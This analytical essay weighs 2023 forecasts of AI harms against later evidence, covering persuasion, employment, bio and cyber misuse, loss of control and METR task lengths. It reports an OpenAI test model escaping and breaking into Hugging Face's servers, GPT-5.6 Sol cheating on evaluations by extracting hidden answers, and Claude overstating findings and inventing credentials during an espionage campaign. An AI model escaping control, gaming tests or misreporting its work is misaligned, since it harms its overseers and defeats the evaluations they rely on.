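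| Human persuaders | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (those who returned) | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for preparation time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching round, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

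The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. For both humans and AI, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

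In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is also the closest the paper comes to commercial persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Salvi and co-authors as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from buying a car, and Hackenburg and colleagues say the results may differ when more is at stake.

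These numbers are a poor basis for predicting election results. The participants were paid to sit through a long conversation that most voters would quit. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations, but nobody has shown that those conversations have the effect measured in the experiments.

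Persuasion fits poorly into either list. A campaign that uses a chatbot to make true arguments for a lawful policy isn't spreading misinformation, and it is hardly the kind of bad actor Eiras and colleagues had in mind. But it may still win because it could afford the better model. The risk has grown as models have become more capable, as well as more widely used. Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, so the propaganda that Amodei called a short-term risk in 2023 came from weaker tools than those in use now.

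### Employment

Amodei said that AI's effects on employment did not fit neatly into one period. By 2026 there was evidence that AI was already having a narrow effect on employment.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

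The 19% is a relative gap, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment had grown by 23% in the less exposed jobs and stayed flat in the exposed ones. Part of the gap did come from falling employment in the exposed jobs. In the first version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 13% relative fall for young workers in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that hit particular firms. The declines were concentrated where AI is more likely to replace human work than to assist it. The gap has widened steadily since then.

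A gap like this can exist without a jump in graduate unemployment. Someone who can't find a first job in software may take one in a shop or go back to university, and wouldn't count as unemployed in either case. Many graduates never wanted the exposed jobs. So steady unemployment figures would be good evidence against a general collapse in work for graduates, but weak evidence against a problem in a few occupations.

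Whether AI caused the gap is harder to establish, and remote work is one rival explanation. Many jobs that involve a computer all day are exposed to AI and can also be done from home, and an employer may be reluctant to hire a beginner whom nobody will be in the office to train. That would hurt young workers more than experienced ones, which is also the pattern attributed to AI. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out occupations that suit remote work, and their results held. The results also held when they left out technology firms, which might have been cutting back for reasons unrelated to AI. The first test is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, but remote work could still have contributed to the gap in the occupations they left out.

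The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. If hiring was already weakening in the spring or summer, something else must have started the decline, even if AI made it worse later. AI is probably part of the cause, but its share is so far uncertain.

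The payroll records cover American workers, so they can't confirm or refute the warning by Eiras and colleagues about low-income countries. They do suggest that age matters within an occupation, which neither scheme predicted.

### How long the harms last

A near-term harm can last for a week or for decades. The effects of persuasion mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm, but people may talk to the same chatbot every day, and the experiments did not test whether repetition makes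 the effect last.

Sexual images are more persistent. HealthDay reports that 87% of the adults affected said the images had harmed their health, relationships, career or finances. Removal is slow and incomplete even when a platform has strong reasons to act. Particle.news reports that 29% of the sexualized images of minors in the CCDH's sample were still online after X had begun to restrict Grok. Anyone who saved an image may also still have it on their phone after the post is deleted. The lasting harm is better documented than the growth in the number of victims. Henry told reporters that researchers do not yet know how fast that number is rising.

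Harm to employment could have the longest-lasting effects, although it is too early to measure them. Beginners learn much of a trade in their first job. Those who don't get one may catch up when hiring recovers, or they may stay behind people only a few years older. Employers could suffer too, since a firm that hires no junior programmers in 2026 will have fewer senior ones to promote in 2036. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting similar slow effects. The same payroll records could show whether workers who were 22 in 2026 have caught up by age 30.

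## Harms placed in the mid term

Amodei's medium-term category contains fewer harms than his short-term one, but they are much more severe. He warned the Senate that people could misuse biology to cause large-scale destruction, and that fast progress in science and engineering could change the balance of power between nations. This is the easiest part of his testimony to check because the period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

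Eiras and colleagues thought that AI added little to the danger, because a would-be attacker mainly lacks materials and equipment.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's argument begins with the growth in the chips and algorithms that go into a model. He had helped document the smooth improvement of AI systems while at OpenAI in 2018, and he said he had seen the trend continue many times since, so he saw no reason for it to stop in the next two or three years.

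The inference from resources to abilities is weaker. Amodei supported it by observing that AI systems often go from failing at a task to doing it routinely within a couple of years. In 2021, he said, the idea of an AI telling a good joke seemed absurd, but by 2023 chatbots did it frequently. This pattern is a good reason to expect surprises, but we can't use it to predict which abilities will come next, and making a weapon requires very different abilities from telling a joke.

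Amodei extrapolated from Anthropic's six-month study of biological risks that the models of 2025 or 2026 might fill in all the specialist steps that textbooks leave out. According to Hendrix's transcript, he told senators that the need for this expertise was one thing that "currently keeps us safe from attacks". Without that protection, many more people would have the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack.

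Amodei's forecast of a substantial risk applied only to a world without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had already trained its models to be less willing to answer dangerous questions and had built systems to detect users who asked them. A year without an attack can't refute the forecast, because the safeguards may have worked. Researchers can still test it by switching the safeguards off and measuring how much a model helps. Amodei also doubted that careful companies could solve the problem alone, since someone could steal a model, build one from scratch or adapt an open one.

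His conclusion also depends on the premise that a lack of knowledge is what stops people who want to carry out such an attack. If they would fail anyway because they couldn't get the ingredients, a chatbot that could answer all their questions would make little difference.

### The materials argument

Eiras and colleagues reject that premise. In the longer version of their paper, they divide the risks of AI into informational and material ones. Informational risks, such as misinformation and the theft of intellectual property, arise mainly online. Material risks arise in the physical world, where an attacker has to buy, transport, assemble and deliver things. Eiras and colleagues accept that material risks are much greater threats to humanity, but they think AI matters least there, because the hardest parts have little to do with information and because governments have spent decades building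 controls on nuclear and biological materials.

They use this division in the table of threats that also contains their deepfake ratings. The table covers the skills and resources an attacker would still need after getting past existing safeguards, first against a single low-profile target and then "at scale". These rows are the closest to Amodei's medium-term list, with financial fraud included for comparison.

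| Threat | Type | Existing safeguards | Skills and resources, one target | Skills and resources, at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | Informational | Excellent | Low to medium | Very high |
| Cyberattack or cyberwar | Informational | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
| Nuclear weapon | Material | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
| Biological weapon | Material | Very good | Medium | Very high |
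| Chemical weapon | Material | Very good | Medium | Very high |

Eiras and colleagues call this a qualitative analysis, and some of the ratings are hard to believe. Using a nuclear weapon against one person is surely harder than hacking that person's email, yet both are rated "medium". The distinction between one target and many also fits infectious disease poorly, since the disease can spread from the first victim to others.

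Another reason they doubted that AI would help with biological weapons was that, they argued, biology is so complex and unpredictable that it would be extremely difficult for AI to come up with anything new. They allowed that scientific discoveries or progress in generative AI might change their assessment of both biology and cybersecurity.

Skill doesn't fit neatly into the division between information and materials. At one point Eiras and colleagues list "tacit know-how" alongside chemicals and equipment as something that is hard to acquire. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing rather than reading, like knowing from the feel of dough when to stop kneading. It isn't a material, and customs officers can't stop it at a border. A chatbot might supply some of it by looking at a photo of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong. Much of the disagreement with Amodei is therefore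 about whether a beginner can acquire laboratory skill from a conversation.

### Tests on paper

AI clearly helps beginners with the parts of biology they can do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

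On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which may explain part of the difference. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices didn't use them effectively. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This casts doubt on the assumption in Amodei's forecast that good safeguards could prevent the danger.

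Anthropic's own test results changed over a similar period. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that a 2024 experiment found no evidence that Claude, the company's chatbot, helped with basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet.

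Anthropic then switched on stricter protections because, according to Último Segundo, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training attempt such weapons. Claude Opus 4 was in use by June 2025, about two years after Amodei's testimony. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 level, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Reaching such a level commits a company to stronger safeguards.

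These decisions fit Amodei's timetable well, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A company that can't rule out a danger may not know whether it exists. That uncertainty is a good reason to add protections, because a biological attack would be so bad that waiting for proof would be reckless. But it doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon. The companies also evaluate their own models, and Amodei runs one of them.

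The tests also measured answers and plans. A plan that looks sensible to an expert may still fail when someone who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out.

### The laboratory trial

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments, so a team led by the research group Active Site studied the question that summer.

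*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together served as a model for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

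The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
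| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The result amounts to four people in the group with AI and five in the group without it, so AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so they pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore slightly reduce a beginner's chances or more than double them, although some benefit is more likely than none.

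Other results also suggested a benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% compared with 63%. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and make more progress, but it didn't increase the number who finished.

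Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. The heaviest AI users were no more likely than the lightest to succeed at growing cells. In the DNA assembly task, models frequently recommended the wrong materials.

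In their trial, Hong and colleagues did not test how hard it is for an attacker to obtain materials. Their participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory to choose from. If Eiras and colleagues are right that buying and shipping are the main obstacles, a real attacker would do worse than these students, with or without AI.

But the trial does show that getting materials isn't the only obstacle, since about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks with everything they needed close at hand. Eiras and colleagues were right that having information on a screen is different from being able to act on it, but the controls on materials that they emphasised most were not what stopped these novices.

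### What held the novices back

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It attributes the lack of uplift partly to the AI systems, rather than entirely to the obvious explanation, beginners' lack of tacit knowledge.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked again at the DNA task, which starts with a choice of ingredients that a person can make entirely at a computer. They checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination and a method that could have worked in their final attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. According to the original records, 56 people had requested the right ingredients, which gives a success rate of 21% and seems to show that most people failed at the bench. Many of those 56 had also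 requested wrong ingredients.

The true rate for beginners who get good advice may be lower. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and therefore better at the lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others might have failed later anyway, and present the figure as an upper estimate. Still, many of the novices had no chance of success by the time they began the hands-on work. Better models could also remove the obstacle of wrong advice.

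SecureBio's scientists go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. Experienced scientists may underestimate how hard their own first months were. But the trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult, without AI or a teacher.

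### Why a trial from 2025 can't settle the question

The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, so it covered only the first four weeks of the year in which Amodei expected the danger to arrive. Participants also got the best models of that summer late in the trial, with GPT-5 available from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from four days before the end. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI had not supplied "all the missing pieces" to ordinary beginners after two years, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI had done so after three.

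Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Models and their tools keep improving, and people are getting more practice at using them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

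Better advice still might not produce many more successes, because beginners may lack the manual skill to follow it. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with 2026 models and more participants, since so few completed the tasks the first time. A trial with people who already have some laboratory training would also be valuable. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI may add most to the risk they pose.

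A large effect in such a trial wouldn't translate directly into a large risk of attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine a repeat that found AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans, so they evidently thought other obstacles would still stop many attackers. Their estimate is informed opinion rather than a measurement, and similar forecasters overestimated completion rates in the first trial.

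### Materials and new designs since 2024

Events since 2024 partly support the emphasis on materials. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a *Science* report that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism. Eiras and colleagues wanted governments to rely on this kind of control. But they had already rated the safeguards against biological weapons as "very good", with restrictions at every point in the supply chain. If that had been true, officials would have had less reason to tighten the rules.

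Their doubt that AI could produce anything new in biology now looks wrong. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that generative AI had helped to compose complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect bacteria. The models were trained specifically on genetic data and were not chatbots. Eiras and colleagues had rightly recommended that developers limit access to specialised biological tools where possible, but they underestimated how soon this precaution would matter.

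Some experts now worry more about those specialised models than about chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots such as Claude have so far had a "relatively limited" net effect on biological risk, according to a Greek account by enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as models designed for biological research develop. A system that can design a virus is mainly useful to people who already know what to do with the design, so it poses a different danger from the one Amodei described to the Senate.

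### The verdict on biology

Amodei was roughly right about when companies would have to take the danger seriously. By the summer of 2025, models gave beginners substantial help on paper, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had added protections because they couldn't rule out something worse. His stronger claim, that AI would fill in every missing step, had not come true for most beginners by August 2025 and remains unproven for the models of 2026. His forecast still held up better than the view of Eiras and colleagues, who said that AI did little to raise existing biosecurity risks. About a year later, companies had begun to act on those risks.

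Neither side fully explains what stopped the novices. Lack of knowledge was an obstacle, as Amodei said, and wrong answers from AI may have stopped some of them. But practical skill also mattered, and nobody has tested how far controls on materials would have stopped them. Eiras and colleagues were right to doubt that information is enough to produce a weapon, but their explanation was too narrow.

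The attempts that companies have reported also look different from what Amodei feared most, which was that AI would enable more kinds of people to attack. Último Segundo reports that the users Anthropic blocked in 2026 were scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons, and enikos.gr adds that some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories. Such users already have skills and equipment, so AI would save them time rather than make them experts. Trained people may be easier to notice, however, because their questions are more specific. A blocked request doesn't prove that the user wanted a weapon, since much the same research can serve medicine.

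### Cyberattacks

In his written testimony, Amodei suspected that misuse similar to that in biology "may be possible in the cyber, chemical, and nuclear domains", but he described no cyber study and gave no separate date for cyberattacks.

Attackers can exploit zero-days, which are flaws that nobody else knows about and that defenders have therefore had no time to fix. Zero-days are rare and can be worth more than $100,000, so people had a strong incentive to find them with AI, but Eiras and colleagues saw "no evidence to date" that this was possible. They believed that models trained on existing attacks were poor at inventing new ones. Attackers could instead use AI to exploit known flaws, but they would then have to search huge numbers of computers for any that lacked updates, and defenders would easily notice.

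This leaves out a third possibility, that AI could do the ordinary work of a skilled hacker. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage operation against about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers relied mainly on existing tools and didn't need AI to invent a new exploit. They also chose their targets instead of scanning the internet at random. Claude gave them extra labour, and a lack of labour had always limited how many tailored attacks a group could run at once.

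Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product, and outsiders can't check most of the account. It also said Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up login details, so human operators still had to check its work. Even so, the campaign is better evidence of misuse than anything available for biology, because it involved real attackers and victims.

Tests also suggest that models are getting better at cyberattacks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that a model had for the first time in its tests completed a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The simulation had no active defenders, which is a serious limitation here because Eiras and colleagues had argued that defenders would notice a large attack. In May the institute reported that the newest models were doing better on its cyber tasks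 than expected from an already fast trend.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model qualifies for this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. Either ability would go well beyond what Eiras and colleagues thought likely from AI at its existing rate of progress. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but it goes against the company's commercial interest in selling the model widely.

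Amodei's suspicion about cyberattacks was more accurate on timing than his detailed forecast about biology. The campaign became public four months into his period of July 2025 to July 2026, although the "Critical" rating came two months after that period ended. Eiras and colleagues may have been right that there was no evidence when they wrote, and they said that progress could change that. But the lack of evidence was a poor basis for calling the threat merely "perceived" throughout a stage in which they expected models to keep improving.

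Their division between informational and material risks holds up better. A cyberattack needs no laboratory or controlled ingredients, so it makes sense that AI helped hackers before it helped novice biologists. Eiras and colleagues wrote that AI was less useful for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Amodei, who had studied biology most closely, gave it most of his attention.

They were also right that defenders can notice an attack with AI, since Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and banned the accounts. But Anthropic could do so because the attackers were using a model on its servers. If they had downloaded an open model of similar ability, the kind of release Eiras and colleagues defended, the developer would have had no accounts to ban.

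## Harms placed in the long term

Most of the harms discussed so far require a person to send the scam, follow the bad advice or order the break-in. The long-term category adds harms that an AI system could cause on its own. Amodei includes loss of control, catastrophic mistakes and, at the extreme, a threat to humanity.

A loss of control differs from a catastrophic mistake because operators can no longer correct the system. An obedient system managing a country's power grid could black out the whole country by misreading one fault, but its operators could correct it the next morning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified at the same hearing as Amodei, has worked on the problem of control for years. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked how people can "maintain power, forever" over entities that will become more powerful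 than they are. This is harder than most engineering problems because the safeguards can never fail, even after working for thirty years.

Eiras and colleagues give a longer list, which begins with causes of extinction or irreversible catastrophe that earlier writers had proposed: automated warfare, bioterrorism, rogue AI agents, and cyberwarfare that leaves technological systems unusable. They add eleven risks of AGI that would not threaten humanity's survival. They expect four of these whether AGI is open or closed: a more uniform global culture, weaker social ties, mass unemployment, and inequality. They think closed AGI would worsen the other seven, which include manipulation, mental illness, the decline of people's thinking skills, and "neo-feudalism", in which the first companies to own AGI become so dominant that prices and regulation stop restraining them.

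Some of the harms placed in the long term have already begun without AGI. Chatbots have out-persuaded expert debaters, and Eiras and colleagues themselves noted that by some measures people already preferred chatbots to other humans. These are near-term harms that AGI might worsen. Extinction is different because it has no smaller version to study.

The two schemes also differ on power. Amodei put the balance of power between nations in the medium term, and his long-term category doesn't mention power. Eiras and colleagues were more worried about a company or a single government controlling AGI that nobody else could effectively oversee, which could happen even in a country at peace. The omission from Amodei's list is awkward because he runs one of the companies that might end up in that position.

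### Autonomy and general intelligence

Amodei tied the long term to autonomy because he worried about control. A chatbot that just answers questions can do physical harm only if somebody acts on its answers, and that person may hesitate or notice a mistake. A system that acts directly on the world removes this check, even if it isn't especially clever. He admitted that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but believed they were "at least potentially real". Anthropic had already built tests for early signs of them.

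Eiras and colleagues may have chosen a boundary based on ability because they were asking whether developers should release their models. Once a model is public, its users decide how much autonomy to give it, so the developer mainly has to judge what the model could do, whoever uses it.

Eiras and colleagues based their definition of AGI on what three earlier definitions had in common. One required a system to be at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Another required reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all at human level or above. The third, by the researcher François Chollet, required the ability to learn tasks that nobody had specified in advance. Eiras and colleagues define AGI as high performance on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks. This is easier to satisfy than any of the three earlier definitions because it drops both the comparison with humans and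 the ability to learn new tasks.

Even so, Eiras and colleagues thought AGI might never arrive and called discussion of its risks "highly speculative". They also argued that nobody can prove or disprove that the chance of extinction from AGI is above zero. The same is true of many events that have never happened, and governments still prepare for some of them. The size of the chance matters more, and Eiras and colleagues didn't estimate it. They also recommend releasing AGI openly on the basis of benefits that are equally speculative.

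### The case for opening AGI

Eiras and colleagues argue that openness lowers existential risk. Their argument depends on technical alignment, their term for an AI system behaving in line with the intentions, values and safety requirements of its creators and providers. They think openness makes AGI less likely to arrive before developers learn how to achieve this, and less dangerous if it arrives afterwards.

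If AGI comes first, it might become uncontrollable. Eiras and colleagues concede that nobody could then contain it, so they expect the distinction between open and closed systems to break down. Openness could therefore help only beforehand, and they suggest it could bring in more researchers, give early warning and let the public monitor closed systems.

Anyone with the skill can study an open model, whereas only a company's staff and invited guests can fully study a closed one. The larger group of researchers studying open models would probably try a wider range of ideas. But companies with closed models can expand their safety work too. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that the working time OpenAI's researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers. The growth sped up after a serious accident in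 July, so it does not prove that companies will act early enough on their own.

Openness also attracts people who want to make models more capable. If alignment and capabilities work both double in speed, AGI arrives sooner and developers may be no better prepared for it. Openness helps only if it speeds up alignment work more than capabilities work, and Eiras and colleagues give no evidence that it would.

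Their second mechanism, early warning, relies on people noticing dangerous behaviour in open models while there is still time to respond. But Eiras and colleagues found that open models performed worse than closed ones. If danger grows with ability, it should usually appear in closed models first. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, Hugging Face announced the attack by an autonomous AI system before it knew the system was OpenAI's. An outsider did raise the alarm, but by watching its own servers, which didn't require a copy of the model.

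Public monitoring is the weakest of the three mechanisms. Eiras and colleagues suggest that people could use open AGI to watch how closed AGI systems behave, but a monitor needs access to the closed system, which an open model can't supply. Even when a company grants access, it can limit what monitors publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a study in late 2026, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published.

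Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could show others how to go faster. This argument is convenient for a company with trade secrets, but it is also a serious objection to Eiras and colleagues, because information that helps outsiders judge a danger may also help them create it. Laws that gave independent inspectors full access could reduce this conflict without making the models public.

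If developers solve technical alignment before AGI arrives, Eiras and colleagues worry about who will control it. Cigarette companies, drug manufacturers and social media companies have all been accused of putting profit ahead of people's health. A company with an obedient AGI would have far more power than any of them, and existing checks might fail. If everyone had AGI, regulators could use it to watch companies and consumers could use it to protect themselves. This is the strongest part of their case because it relies much more on how companies have behaved than on guesses about how AGI would work.

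Technical alignment only means that a system serves its creators and providers, so an open AGI that a terrorist group had retrained could be perfectly aligned with the terrorists. Eiras and colleagues' argument about power mostly concerns rogue people inside large organisations. People with equal weapons can keep each other in check only if defence is about as easy as attack. That may be true of computer security, where a defender can use AI to find and fix flaws, but it seems much less likely for an engineered disease.

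Owning a copy of AGI also wouldn't make a consumer group as powerful as a large company. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth. These prices may be well above the cost of running the models, but people with free weights would still have to pay for chips and electricity. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their entry on neo-feudalism, where they predict that capital, infrastructure and data will strongly favour the largest players.

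They also hope that an open and aligned AGI could help societies resolve conflicts and cooperate on problems such as climate change. They call this the only path to AGI that could guarantee safety, but admit that alignment research is not advanced enough to build it.

The concession about uncontrollable AGI holds in that extreme case, because it makes little difference who was allowed to download a system that nobody can contain. But many systems could be hard, though not impossible, to control. AI would probably pass through these intermediate cases before reaching the extreme one. Closed development is safer in them because nobody can recall an open model.

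### How much longer the tasks have become

Eiras and colleagues expected AI agents in the mid term, but no radical gain in capability. METR's task lengths are useful for checking this forecast. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

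The values in the table are approximate. Most come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The GPT-4 value comes from METR's January 2026 estimates, and the value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
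| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's estimate) | At least 16 hours |

The increase from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview is radical. It is at least 270-fold, or about eight doublings in just over three years.

The recent values are very uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. In a May 2026 notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. Its measured task length ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR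 treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

A 16-hour task length means that a model would fail half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person who is new to the project 16 hours. This doesn't show that the model can work unsupervised for 16 hours or replace someone for two working days, because METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that change.

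METR can calculate a length for higher success rates too. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, which amounts to this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) gives the task length for an 80% success rate as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks.

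AI has progressed more slowly at real work than these tests suggest. OpenAI estimates that, in October 2026, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data like this that extrapolations of METR's results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that AI can do much less in practice than the extrapolations suggest. But OpenAI's figure for March was 23%, so its agents' success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months.

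The results also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR tested judgment more directly in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Ability on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

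### Whether there has been a new advance

For Eiras and colleagues, the long term begins only when a technological advance produces large gains. The best candidate for such an advance is the reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a huge number of problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example.

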